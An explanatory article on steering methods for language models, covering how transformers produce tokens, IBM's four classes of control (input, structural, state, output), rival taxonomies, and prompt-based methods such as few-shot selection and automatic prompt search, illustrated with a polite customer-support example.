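# Steering methods for language models: input, structural, state and output controls

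## How a language model produces text and what steering it means

Steering a language model means deliberately changing how it behaves, for example by making it answer in a certain style, follow its instructions more closely, or decline requests it would otherwise fulfil. The best-known way is to reword the prompt. People also retrain the model on new examples, alter the numbers inside it while it runs, or replace the procedure that picks its words. Researchers at IBM sort these methods into four classes (input, structural, state and output controls) by where each one acts. Telling these places apart requires knowing roughly how a model gets from a prompt to a reply.

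Suppose an online shop runs a customer-support model. A customer writes, "Where is my order? It was due on Monday." The model replies, "Your order is delayed. Check the tracking page." The reply is correct but curt. The shop would like a more polite reply that gives the same facts about the order but adds an apology and replaces the command with a suggestion. The example is realistic, since IBM Research's blog post *Lightweight tools for 'steering' LLMs down the right path* mentions enterprise settings where a safe, polite tone is essential.

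### From the prompt to a score for every token

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. Large models are neural networks, almost always transformers, and their behaviour depends on parameters, which are numbers set during training. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. Most parameters are weights, the multipliers inside the network, and "the weights" commonly means all the parameters. The weights stay fixed while the model answers prompts.

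The shop's software puts a system prompt, a standing instruction that sets the model's role and tone, in front of the customer's question, and the support model receives both as one string. Jurafsky and Martin report that the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1,700 words long and includes an instruction to keep a natural, warm and empathetic tone in casual or emotional conversations. This input text is the first thing the shop could change, for example by adding "Answer politely" to the system prompt.

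A program called a tokenizer then cuts the string into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, most tokens are whole words, but in other languages they tend to be smaller. One 12-word German title in the textbook becomes 27 tokens. Every token has a number in the model's vocabulary, which the model uses to look up a row in a large table, the embedding matrix E. The row is a vector of d numbers, where d was 512 in the original transformer of 2017 and is far larger in current models. In the simplest design, the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The rest of the network works on the sum, written xᵢ for the token at position i.

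E is part of the weights, so editing one of its rows changes how the model represents the corresponding token in every future prompt. One can also leave E unchanged and replace the vectors passed to the layers above, which accept any vector of d numbers, even one that matches no token.

From here on, each position carries a running vector, the residual stream. It passes through a stack of transformer layers (the textbook calls them blocks), 12 of them in a small model and 96 in the largest version of GPT-3, with more in some later models. Each layer reads the stream and adds two results to it, the first from attention and the second from a feed-forward network:

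rᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(xᵢ; x₁, …, xᵢ)

hᵢ = rᵢ + FFN(rᵢ)

The formulas leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers before each of the two operations to keep them in a workable range. Each layer's hᵢ is the next layer's xᵢ. Since layers only add to the stream, an early layer's contribution remains available to all later ones unless something cancels it. In the early layers the stream represents the token at its own position, but near the top it usually represents the token that should come next, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in an earlier draft of the textbook.

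Activations are the vectors that the network computes in the residual stream and inside each layer. They exist only while the model runs. Someone with access to the running model can insert a hook, a piece of code that reads an activation and adds something to it or overwrites it. The hook doesn't change the weights, so the model behaves as before once the hook is removed.

Attention is the one operation that moves information between positions. Without it, the stream above the final token of the prompt would carry nothing about the order or about Monday. The computation for one attention head goes as follows. The head multiplies each position's vector by three weight matrices and so obtains a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query at position i with the key at every position j up to and including i:

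score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ

Here dₖ is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax function, which also appears at the end of the network, converts the scores into attention weights αᵢⱼ, which are positive and sum to 1. The head multiplies each value vector by its attention weight and adds the results, and a further matrix brings the sum back to length d. In the textbook's example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the token "it" has high attention weights for "chicken" and "road", the two things it could refer to. A layer has several heads working in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original transformer has eight per layer.

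The model computes attention weights afresh for every prompt, so they are not parameters, although parameters are also called weights. The matrices that produce the queries, keys and values are parameters. An engineer can change either, but only a change to the parameters carries over to later prompts. If the shop's system prompt contains "Answer politely" and the model mostly ignores it, an engineer could raise the attention weights on those two words during the run. Each head's weights sum to 1, so the rest of the prompt would then receive a smaller share.

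The feed-forward network works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, which in the original transformer stretches it from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets all negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the old length:

FFN(x) = ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The matrices are the same at every position but differ between layers. Steering can again change the parameters (W₁, W₂, b₁, b₂) or the activations that pass through.

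After the last layer, the model uses only the vector at the final position to predict the next token. It multiplies this vector by an unembedding matrix, often the transpose of the embedding matrix E, to get one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

### Choosing a token and starting again

Softmax turns the logits u into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

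pₖ = exp(uₖ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

The decoding rule, which is not part of the network, picks a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. According to Jurafsky and Martin, people rarely use it with large models because the text comes out generic and repetitive. Sampling tokens in proportion to their probabilities produces odd tokens too often, because each one is improbable but there are so many of them. A common compromise is to divide all logits by a temperature τ before the softmax. The next table gives the textbook's example for the words "So long and thanks for", with a vocabulary cut down to four tokens. The last column, added here, is calculated with the logit of "the" raised by 0.5 and τ = 1.

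| Token | Logit | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 10 | "the" + 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | .44 | .59 | .95 | .27 | .37 |
| the | 0.9 | .33 | .32 | .05 | .26 | .45 |
| your | 0.1 | .15 | .07 | 0 | .24 | .12 |
| that | −0.5 | .08 | .02 | 0 | .23 | .07 |

Temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution but never changes the order of the candidates. Adding to a single logit can change the order, and here adding half a point to the logit for "the" is enough to put it ahead of "all". In the support model, the same method could make "Sorry" more likely than "Your" as the first word of the reply. This requires access only to the logits, not to the layers that produce them.

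The model then appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the cycle until the chosen token is one that marks the end. In causal models, no position draws on later ones, so the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the reply grows. Serving software therefore stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them at every step. If someone alters the activations of a prompt token, the layers above compute altered keys and values from them, and every later token of the reply draws on these through the cache.

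Because each token depends on all the earlier ones, the probability of a complete reply y = (y₁, …, yₙ) to a prompt x is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A small change early in a reply can therefore greatly affect the rest of it. Once the reply has begun with "Sorry", the model will probably continue with the kind of text that follows an apology, even if nobody intervenes at any later step. A bad early token affects later text in the same way.

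A change in one place also shows up in others. An added instruction changes the text, which in turn changes the activations, attention weights and logits. Jurafsky and Martin note that prompting in general changes the context and the activations but leaves the model's weights the same. Nearly all steering methods end up changing token probabilities, so sorting them by what they affect would put nearly all of them in one group. Sorting them by where someone intervenes is more informative, though some methods are still hard to place.

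### What counts as steering

The base model is the model before any steering. (Jurafsky and Martin use "base model" more narrowly, for a model that has completed only its first stage of training, on raw text. The shop's base model has also been trained to follow instructions.) Given a prompt x and parameters θ, its distribution over outputs is p_θ(x). Steering changes this distribution. Under random sampling, the support model may well produce an occasional courteous reply by luck, but that doesn't help the shop, which wants courteous replies to become much more frequent over many questions and many draws.

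A group at IBM has defined steering in two ways. The documentation for its software toolkit, AI Steerability 360, defines it broadly as "any deliberate action to change a model's behavior". The paper on the toolkit, *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), which appeared at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, narrows this to "any lightweight, deliberate control of the model's behavior".

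The difference matters most for full fine-tuning, which continues training all the model's weights on new data. Suppose the shop collects several thousand courteous replies and fine-tunes its model on them. The first definition covers this, because it is a deliberate action that changes the model's behaviour, but it is hardly lightweight. Yet Miehling and colleagues list fine-tuning among their structural controls, and their own example of steering in practice is supervised fine-tuning followed by a second round of training on human preferences. IBM Research's blog post presents steering as an alternative to the time and expense of fine-tuning, then a few paragraphs later counts fine-tuning as one of the ways to steer.

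*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), a benchmark paper, defines steering more narrowly, as an intervention at inference time that either places text before the prompt or modifies the activations with a vector. This definition excludes any change to the weights, however little compute it takes.

The broad definition is more useful for comparing methods. The shop has to choose between a sentence in the system prompt and a fine-tuning run, and a definition that excludes fine-tuning can't help with that choice. "Lightweight" is also a matter of degree, since some forms of fine-tuning train only a small added module and use far less compute than the full procedure. One awkward consequence of the broad definition is that training a model to follow instructions and then to match human preferences counts as steering if the base is the raw pretrained model, because both steps deliberately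 change its behaviour. Whether something is steering thus depends on the starting model, so it helps to name that model. The definition still excludes unintended changes, such as the support model becoming ruder after an update meant to improve its arithmetic.

IBM uses "steerability" to mean how easily, and how far, one can steer a model to a given behaviour. A support model might become polite after one added sentence but get no more polite whatever else one tries, while another might need much more steering but end up more polite. Steerability can also vary by behaviour, so a model that readily becomes more polite may be hard to make briefer.

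Some authors apply the word "steerability" to single interventions. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) examines whether one can predict early in decoding if a given intervention on a model's hidden states (its activations) will work. The study collected 1.4 million labelled outputs from steered models, covering 150 concepts, and trained a classifier on the hidden states from the first few decoding steps. On concepts absent from its training data, the classifier predicted success or failure with a macro-F1 of about 0.7, where 1 would be perfect. The early states therefore contain considerable information about the outcome, but the classifier's predictions will still often be wrong. Steerability in this sense is better seen as varying with the concept and the particular output than as a fixed trait of a model.

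The target effect of steering is how much the wanted behaviour appears afterwards. A side effect is any other, unintended change. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* includes both in its criterion, which requires a steered output to express the target concept better while still following its instructions and reading fluently. For the support model, the target effect is politeness, and likely side effects are longer replies, apologies for things that are not the shop's fault, or so many polite phrases that the delivery date is hard to find.

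## The four classes of control and the tests that separate them

Miehling and colleagues give each class a formula. All four start from the base model's distribution p_θ(x), and each alters one part of it.

- Input control, p_θ(σ(x)). In words: the outputs of the base model when it receives the altered prompt σ(x). The Greek letter sigma stands for a prompt adapter, a function that takes one prompt and returns another. The shop's adapter could put "Answer politely" in front of every customer's question.
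- Structural control, p_θ'(x). In words: the outputs of a model with altered parameters, θ' ("theta prime"), for the original prompt. θ' covers new values for the existing weights as well as the weights of any added modules.
- State control, p_θ^h(x). In words: the outputs of the base model for the original prompt while the hooks h rewrite some of its internal values. The raised h is a label, not a power.
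- Output control, d(p_θ)(x). In words: the outputs for the original prompt when the decoding function d works on the base model. Since d takes the whole model as its argument, it may run the model several times, for instance to write a few continuations and keep the best one.

Each formula reduces to p_θ(x) if the control does nothing, that is, if σ returns the prompt unchanged, θ' equals θ, there are no hooks, or d is the ordinary decoding rule. The formulas also match the toolkit's code. To add an input control, a programmer writes a function that returns a prompt adapter. A structural control needs a training routine, a state control needs a function that returns hooks, and an output control needs a new text-generation function.

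### Control, persistence and access

The formulas can leave doubt about how to classify particular methods. IBM's *Steering Controls*, part of the toolkit's documentation, therefore adds three requirements for each class: control (what the method changes), persistence (what remains after someone removes it), and access (which parts of the model the user needs to reach).

| Class | Control | Persistence | Access |
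|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Changes only the prompt | Temporary: removing the prompt adapter gives back the base model | No access to the model's internals |
| Structural | Changes the weights, or adds modules or layers to the network | Persistent: the change is part of the checkpoint until someone reloads the old weights or undoes the edit | Parameters and, typically, gradients |
| State | Writes to activations, attention weights or other internal values; the weights stay fixed | Temporary: removing the hooks gives back the base behaviour | Internal values, in order to place hooks |
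| Output | Replaces or constrains the decoding procedure; prompt, internal values and weights stay the same | Temporary: removing the decoding control gives back the base behaviour | Logits or token probabilities, and for some methods activations |

According to IBM, the control requirement for input controls forbids changing the model's parameters, states or logits. The requirement only makes sense if it applies to what the user changes directly, not to what the model then computes from it. Otherwise no prompt could pass, because every added word changes the activations and the logits.

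Persistence separates structural controls from the other three classes but does not separate those three from each other. This is because, of the things that controls change, only the weights are stored in the checkpoint, the file from which the model loads. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) remark in *From Weights to Activations*, a comparison of ways to adapt models, that researchers rarely measure reversibility because the answer is often trivial. Fine-tuning is hard to reverse, and methods that do not change the model itself are easy to reverse.

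If the shop removes a hook halfway through a conversation, the base behaviour does not fully return until the next conversation. The key-value cache still holds keys and values that the model computed under the hook, and the model still reads its earlier steered replies.

The classes can be ranked roughly by the access they need, from a text box, through logits and activations, up to weights and gradients. Gradients are the derivatives a training program uses to adjust each weight. IBM's "typically" allows for model merging, which combines the weights of finished models without further training. The ranking doesn't settle every case, because an output control may also need activations, for example to judge a candidate token by the internal values it produces. Such a control differs from a state control because it reads the activations without changing them. The control requirement therefore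 separates most cases, and the answers on persistence and access largely follow from it.

### Placing five methods

If the shop puts three old customer questions, each with a courteous answer, in front of every new question, it is using few-shot prompting. This is an input control because only the text changes, deleting the examples restores the old behaviour, and anyone who can type a prompt can do it. Software may select the examples (the toolkit can draw them at random from a pool), but it does so before the model receives anything.

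The shop could instead fine-tune the model on its courteous answers. Training turns θ into θ', and the politeness appears without any examples in the prompt. The shop has to load the old checkpoint to get the curt model back. The training program needs the weights and their gradients. On all three counts, this is a structural control. IBM Research notes that the examples in a few-shot prompt can also serve as training data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour better replies over worse ones. A method's class therefore depends on where the data go in.

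Contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Miehling and colleagues use as their example of activation steering, is a state control, although its preparation phase makes it look structural. In that phase, the user supplies prompts with two kinds of completions, some that show the wanted behaviour and some that show its opposite. The software runs the model on both kinds and averages the differences between their activations to get a steering vector. During generation, a hook at one layer adds a multiple of this vector to the residual stream at every position after the user's prompt. The preparation uses data and starts with the same command as a fine-tuning run in the toolkit, but the vector stays outside the network and θ doesn't change, so removing the hook restores the base model. The user needs to read and write activations, which a service that returns only text doesn't allow.

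PASTA (post-hoc attention steering), also in the toolkit, is a state control that reweights attention. The user marks a span of the prompt, such as "Answer politely", and at selected attention heads the method scales down the attention that goes to everything outside the span. The attention weights it changes are temporary internal values, not parameters, so PASTA isn't a structural control. Although the user has to supply the span for each prompt at run time, PASTA isn't an input control either, because the model receives exactly the same text with and without it.

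Reward-guided decoding uses a second network, a reward model trained to recognise courtesy. The reward model scores candidate continuations while the support model writes, and the decoder raises the logits of those with high scores. The shop needs access to the logits for this, and it can return to ordinary sampling at any time. Although the reward model has weights of its own, the method is an output control rather than a structural one, because the reward model never enters the support model's forward pass. The support model computes the same logits for the same text as before, and the scores only affect what happens to those logits afterwards. Lowering the temperature is an output control for the same reason, if someone does it to change the behaviour.

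Three of these five cases involve training or fitting something beforehand: new weights in one, a steering vector in another and a reward model in the third. Each of the three belongs to a different class, so whether a method involves training is a poor guide to its class.

### Where the classification comes from

IBM Research announced the AI Steerability 360 toolkit, an open-source Python library, on 15 October 2025. In the announcement, Pierre Dognin, one of its developers, said users can push on four "pressure points". IBM Research listed one input control at launch, few-shot prompting. The structural controls were wrappers around two existing libraries, one for fine-tuning and preference training and one for merging models. The two state controls were PASTA and conditional activation steering (CAST). CAST can make a model decline only those prompts that meet a set condition, such as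 containing hate speech. The remaining four methods were output controls.

*Learning to Steer LLMs with AI Steerability 360 and In-Context Explainability 360*, which Miehling and Wei presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS on 2 December 2025, calls the same four places "model control surfaces". The March 2026 paper also uses that term. It appeared in July 2026 in the system demonstrations track of ACL, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. That track is for working software, so the paper spends more space on how to use the toolkit than on defending the classification. By then the toolkit also included CAA and two other activation-steering methods that the announcement had not listed.

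Miehling and colleagues built their toolkit to fill a gap in the available software. They describe many existing libraries for state controls, including TransformerLens and pyvene, and well-established ones for fine-tuning, such as those from Hugging Face. But each tool was generally limited to one class. None of the frameworks supported steering at decoding time, and none covered all four classes, which made it hard to compare, for example, a prompt with a steering vector under equal conditions. Research on combining methods had also mostly been limited to activation steering, whereas a steering pipeline in the toolkit can mix classes.

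As a claim about tools, this is plausible. Sorting methods by where they act is older than the toolkit and not specific to IBM. *SteerVLM* (2025), a paper on steering models that process images as well as text, dates from the same month as the announcement and also sorts methods by where they act, but into different groups: weights, prompts, token embeddings and activations. It counts guided decoding among the prompt-level methods, while IBM gives decoding its own class. It also gives a separate group to soft prompts, which are trained vectors that take the place of prompt words, while IBM puts them under structural controls.

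### Sorting by phase, by learning and by function

An older approach sorts methods by when they act. The survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides them into a training stage and an inference stage. The training stage consists of retraining (building a model from scratch or fundamentally changing its architecture), fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The inference stage consists of prompt engineering, latent space manipulation (changing activations) and decoding-time intervention.

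At this second level, the survey's groups roughly match IBM's classes. Its whole training stage corresponds to structural controls, and its three inference groups correspond to input, state and output controls. The two schemes differ on soft prompts and PPLM. Liang and colleagues put soft prompts under prompt engineering because the model's own parameters stay fixed, even though the vectors must be trained first. PPLM (plug and play language models), a method from 2019, uses a classifier to shift a model's activations while it writes. Liang and colleagues put it under decoding-time intervention, while Miehling and colleagues list it among methods that modify internal states. They differ because PPLM changes activations during decoding, so classifying it by when it acts and by where it acts puts it in different classes.

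IBM's formulas assume a base model with parameters θ, but CTRL, an early model that the survey describes, never had an unsteered version. It was trained from scratch on texts that began with a label such as "Horror" or "Reviews", and a user picks a style by putting one of these labels in the prompt. The formulas can describe the user's label as an input control, but not the training that made the label work.

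The split between training and inference helps with planning because it shows whether most of the work comes before the model goes into use. But it groups a sentence that anyone can type with a hook that only someone with access to the running model can insert. It also suggests that inference-time methods need no training, which is wrong for soft prompts, reward models and many steering vectors. Liang and colleagues' subgroups reduce the first problem, but it remains when authors use only the top level. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025), a paper on controlled generation, divides the field into methods that train the model and methods that alter decoding, and a steering vector fits neither description well.

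*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by how they obtain their intervention. Its evaluation suite, SteerScope, covers 23 methods in four families. Optimization-free methods compute a direction directly from activation statistics, such as the difference between two averages. Directly optimized methods learn the intervention for each target with a training objective. Hypernetwork-based methods train one shared auxiliary network to produce an intervention from a plain-language description of the target. The "non-representation-based" family contains two forms of prompting, full fine-tuning, and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small addition to frozen weights.

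This scheme separates methods that IBM's classes group together. CAA and inference-time intervention (ITI) are both state controls, and the toolkit builds them from the same components. But CAA only averages differences, whereas ITI trains a small classifier for every attention head to find the heads worth steering, so Yang and colleagues put them in different families. Three of their four families divide up what IBM treats as one class. The fourth holds the remaining methods, which have little in common except that they don't operate directly on activations. For example, prompting doesn't change the model and needs no access to its internals, while full fine-tuning rewrites the weights. The scheme omits decoding methods, which is reasonable for a study of activation steering but makes it unsuitable for classifying the whole field.

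The table shows where six kinds of method fall. The entries for Liang and colleagues follow their definitions of the groups, and a dash marks a kind of method that the scheme leaves out.

| Method | IBM | Liang and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting in words | input | inference, prompt engineering | non-representation-based |
| Soft prompts | structural | inference, prompt engineering | – |
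| Full fine-tuning | structural | training, fine-tuning | non-representation-based |
| CAA | state | inference, latent space manipulation | optimization-free |
| ITI | state | inference, latent space manipulation | directly optimized |
| Reward-guided decoding | output | inference, decoding-time intervention | – |

A good reason to classify controls by mechanism is that a mechanism can be checked by reading the code, and the answer won't change with the next benchmark. Ratings of what a user gets can be added to the entries afterwards. Ostermann and colleagues rate prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering on eight such criteria: reliability, generalization, specificity (how far the change stays confined to its target), compute efficiency, data efficiency, composability, usability and reversibility. These criteria are closer to what the shop wants to know than the mechanism is, but the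 ratings on most of them are findings that can change. Ostermann and colleagues base the ratings on published results, call them indicative, and warn that methods with similar ratings may still differ substantially in accuracy. They also reserve the word "steering" for changes to activations and leave out decoding.

### What the place of action predicts

The shop can infer a good deal about a method's access requirements and persistence from its class. If the shop rents a model through a service that returns only text, it can use input controls and little else. If the service also returns logits, it can also use some output controls. If the shop runs the model on its own machines, it can use all four classes. (Some providers fine-tune models for customers, in which case the provider's access is what matters.) If the shop wants to try a politer tone for the holiday season and then drop it,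 it can do so with any class but the structural one without having to restore old weights. These predictions are reliable because they follow almost directly from the definitions. Changing part of a system requires access to that part, and the weights are the only part these methods change that belongs to the saved model.

A control's class affects the limits of what it can do, but it is little guide to how well a given method will, for example, make a support model polite. IBM writes that structural controls usually allow more aggressive changes than input controls, and IBM Research writes that there is only so much one can achieve with prompts. These claims are plausible as descriptions of the limits, since a prompt can only use what the weights already make possible, whereas training can add abilities.

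Controls applied in different places can have similar effects. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, treat prompting as a form of activation steering. They found that a prompt strongly shifts the activations of some tokens and barely affects others, and that popular steering methods fail to reproduce this pattern. They trained a state control to imitate it.

Results can also vary widely within a class. In one comparison by Yang and colleagues, on a small Gemma model, the all-layer version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method raised the expression of a target concept by 1.31 points on a scale from 0 to 2, while adding a plain difference of averages at one layer raised it by 0.31. Both are state controls, and they had the highest and lowest gains of the 13 methods reported, with a generated prompt (0.96) and LoRA (1.08) in between. Knowing a method's class would have been almost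 no help in predicting its gain in this comparison. The shop can use the four classes to rule out methods that it can't apply or couldn't undo, but it has to test the rest on its own customers' questions.

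## Input controls: changing the prompt

An input control works only through the text that its prompt adapter σ returns. In the shop's case, σ would normally leave the customer's question alone and add to the system prompt in front of it. With one instruction and two demonstrations (sample questions with good answers), the support model might receive the following text when a customer asks about the late order:

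> You answer customers' questions about their orders. Answer politely. If a customer writes "Can I still change my address?", a good answer is "Of course! You can change it under 'My orders' until your parcel leaves our warehouse." If a customer writes "The mug arrived broken", a good answer is "I'm so sorry about that. If you send us a photo, we will gladly replace it." Answer this customer: "Where is my order? It was due on Monday."

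The first sentence was already in the system prompt. The adapter added everything else except the customer's own words.

An adapter can return different text for the same prompt. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) defines σ as a function from a prompt to a probability distribution over prompts, which allows adapters to draw examples at random. Two customers who ask the same question may then get different replies, even under greedy decoding, because their prompts contained different examples.

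### Instructions and chain-of-thought prompts

The simplest adapter puts the same hand-written text in front of every question. The writer has a behaviour in mind and chooses wording to produce it. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* that a plain-language prompt can fail to get a result that the same model would produce with different wording. Users have little way of knowing which wording suits a model until they try it.

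A chain-of-thought prompt gets the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The writer adds to the question either a directive such as "Work through this step by step" or demonstrations whose answers include the steps. The adapter again produces only a longer prompt, but the model's output now begins with reasoning, and the final answer depends on it. The support model could first note that the parcel is late and the carrier has it, then write the reply. The shop's software would have to remove the notes before the customer sees them. Chain-of-thought makes sense for questions that take several steps to answer, but there is less reason to expect it to improve the tone. IBM lists it under input controls together with self-consistency, which also involves decoding because it samples several answers.

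### Choosing demonstrations

In few-shot prompting, the adapter picks k examples from a pool of questions with answers and adds them to the prompt. IBM's *FewShot*, the toolkit's notebook on the method, uses positive examples, which show the wanted behaviour, and negative ones, which show what to avoid. In its demonstration, Llama 3.1 8B answers "How many ounces are in a pint?" with a full sentence. With eight terse and eight wordy sample answers in the prompt, it answers "16". A single question isn't proof, but it shows how examples can set a format without anyone having to describe it.

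The shop could pick its examples by hand and use the same ones for every customer, which keeps the prompt predictable. Software could also draw k examples at random for each call, which is the only automatic selection method in IBM's notebook. Another IBM notebook, *Commonsense MCQA*, tests how many random examples are useful. Two small Qwen2.5 models answered 50 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, with up to 100 correctly answered examples in the prompt. The table gives the mean percentage accuracy over five trials.

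| Examples in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 43.2 | 38.4 | 42.8 | 46.8 | 52.0 | 52.8 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 76.0 | 73.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 78.8 | 78.4 | 80.0 |

A single example lowered accuracy in both models. It also made the smaller model favour certain answer positions more strongly, perhaps because it showed only one letter as the right answer. The smaller model gained almost ten points with 50 examples but lost half of that gain with 100. The larger model never gained more than four points, which is too small a gain to support a conclusion with only 50 questions.

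A third way is to choose examples that resemble the new question. *STAYKATE* (2024), a paper on scientific texts, describes this method, known as KATE. An embedding model turns the new question and every example in the pool into vectors. The software ranks the examples by how close their vectors are to the question's, for instance by cosine similarity, and puts the k nearest in the prompt. For a question about a late parcel, it would pick old questions about late parcels.

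*What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (2021) tested the idea on 100 factual questions. GPT-3's answers exactly matched the reference for 46% of them when the prompt contained the ten examples closest to the question, and for 31% when it contained the ten farthest. Similarity clearly matters, but the comparison exaggerates the benefit to users, since nobody would otherwise choose the farthest examples. Random examples would be a fairer baseline. *Effective In-Context Example Selection through Data Compression* (2024) cites findings that the order of the examples also matters, while wrong labels sometimes make no difference. Models may therefore learn the form of an answer from examples more reliably than its content.

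### Searching for a prompt automatically

Automatic prompt search leaves the wording to a program. Zhou and colleagues showed that a language model can run the whole search, in a method they call Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). They state the aim as an optimisation problem:

ρ* = argmax_ρ E[f(ρ, Q, A)]

The goal is to find the instruction ρ with the highest average score f over questions Q with wanted answers A. The user supplies the question-answer pairs and the score function. A language model reads a few of the pairs (five in the main experiments) and proposes instructions that could have led to those answers. The program puts each instruction in front of questions from a random subset of the data, runs the target model and scores its answers. It discards the weaker instructions, tests the rest on more data, and returns the best one. A language model can also write variants of the remaining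 instructions for another round, but this brought little improvement.

The score can be the share of correct answers or the log probability that the target model assigns to the desired answer. Using log probability requires access to token probabilities during the search, but the finished instruction can be entered as ordinary text in any interface. On each of 24 simple language tasks, APE's instructions did at least as well as human-written ones. The interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results, was 0.810 for APE and 0.749 for the human prompts.

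A search selects only for what its score measures. If the shop scored replies by politeness alone, the program might well return an instruction that produces polite replies without a delivery date.

When an instruction fails, the only feedback APE uses is its low score. Later methods also use written feedback. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) describes ProTeGi, which generates corrections in plain language and edits the prompt accordingly, and TextGrad, which passes such comments back through every prompt in a multi-step system. *ReflectivePrompt* (2025) keeps a population of prompts, pairs prompts with different scores, and has a language model write hints for designing better ones.

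*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combines written feedback with this kind of evolutionary search. The program takes a system with simple starting prompts, a set of tasks, a limit on trial runs, and a score function that can also return comments, such as compiler error messages. In each round, it runs one prompt on a small batch of tasks. It then gives a language model the prompt, the record of the runs, the scores and the comments, and the model diagnoses the failures and rewrites the prompt. If the new version scores better on the same batch, the program tests it on a separate validation set and adds it to the pool.

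To choose the next prompt to rewrite, GEPA collects the prompts with the top score on at least one validation task and drops any that another prompt dominates, meaning the other is at least as good on every task and better on some. It then picks one of the rest at random, favoring those with the top score on more tasks. In the shop's search, a prompt that works unusually well for damaged parcels would stay in the pool even if it were mediocre elsewhere, and its lessons could end up in later prompts.

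The search can produce a prompt far longer than the one it starts with. It turned "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query" into a detailed guide to writing the second search query in a question-answering system, with worked examples and warnings against rephrasing the original question. Agrawal and colleagues report an aggregate gain of 13% over the starting prompts, compared with 5.6% for MIPROv2, the previous leading prompt optimizer.

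Three papers from 2026 study parts of this process. *What Should the Reflector See?* examines what evidence to give the model that rewrites the prompt. *Reflective Context Learning* covers the basic operations for optimising a model's context, and *Generalizable Self-Evolving Memory for Automatic Prompt Optimization* covers a memory for the search.

### Measuring how far prompts can steer

How far a prompt can move a model depends partly on where the model starts. In their persona study, Miehling and colleagues put k statements such as "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect" in the system prompt, as principles for the model to follow. They then showed the model other statements about the same trait, asked whether it would say them, and estimated from its yes and no answers how strongly it showed the trait. They did this for 32 traits, in both directions, on six models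 from Meta, IBM and Microsoft. Their steerability index for the positive direction is

γ⁺ = [W(p, p̂⁺) − W(pₖ, p̂⁺)] / W(p̂⁺, p̂⁻)

In this formula, p is the model's unsteered profile, a distribution over how strongly it shows the trait, and pₖ is its profile with k statements in the prompt. The profiles p̂⁺ and p̂⁻ are the two extremes, which a model would get by answering every question in the positive or the negative direction. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The index is therefore the fraction of the full range by which the prompt shifts the profile. If a prompt moves the support model from 0.6 to 0.8 on a politeness scale from 0 to 1, the index is about 0.2. It is negative if the prompt has the opposite of the intended effect.

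One statement moved Llama 3 8B by an average of 0.22 towards the positive end of a trait and 0.56 towards the negative end. It moved IBM's Granite 7B by only 0.05 and 0.16. Adding more statements usually, but not always, increased the effect, and Phi-3 medium was especially erratic. More advanced models tended to move further and to level off after fewer statements.

Miehling and colleagues conclude that models are easier to steer in some directions than in others. Part of this asymmetry may come from the index, which divides by the full range rather than by the room left in each direction. A support model that starts at 0.6 can score at most about 0.4 for becoming more polite but up to 0.6 for becoming ruder. The researchers also acknowledge that the yes and no answers only approximate how a model behaves when it writes freely.

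An index for one trait can't show what else the prompt changed. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, had models rewrite texts and measured four properties of each rewrite: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. With each property on a scale from 0 to 1, a text becomes a point in a four-dimensional space. A request is then an arrow from the source text z₀ to the goal z*, and the rewrite lands at a point ẑ that may be somewhere else. Chang and colleagues split the error, z* − ẑ, into a part along the arrow and a part at right angles to it:

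miscalibration = (size of the error along the arrow) / ‖z* − z₀‖

orthogonality = (size of the error across the arrow) / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

Suppose the shop wants a reply to be 0.4 more polite at the same length, and the new reply is 0.3 more polite and 0.4 longer. The increase in politeness is 0.1 too small, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The reply moved a total distance of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, and the unrequested change in length was 0.4, so orthogonality is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Both scores are zero when a rewrite makes exactly the requested change.

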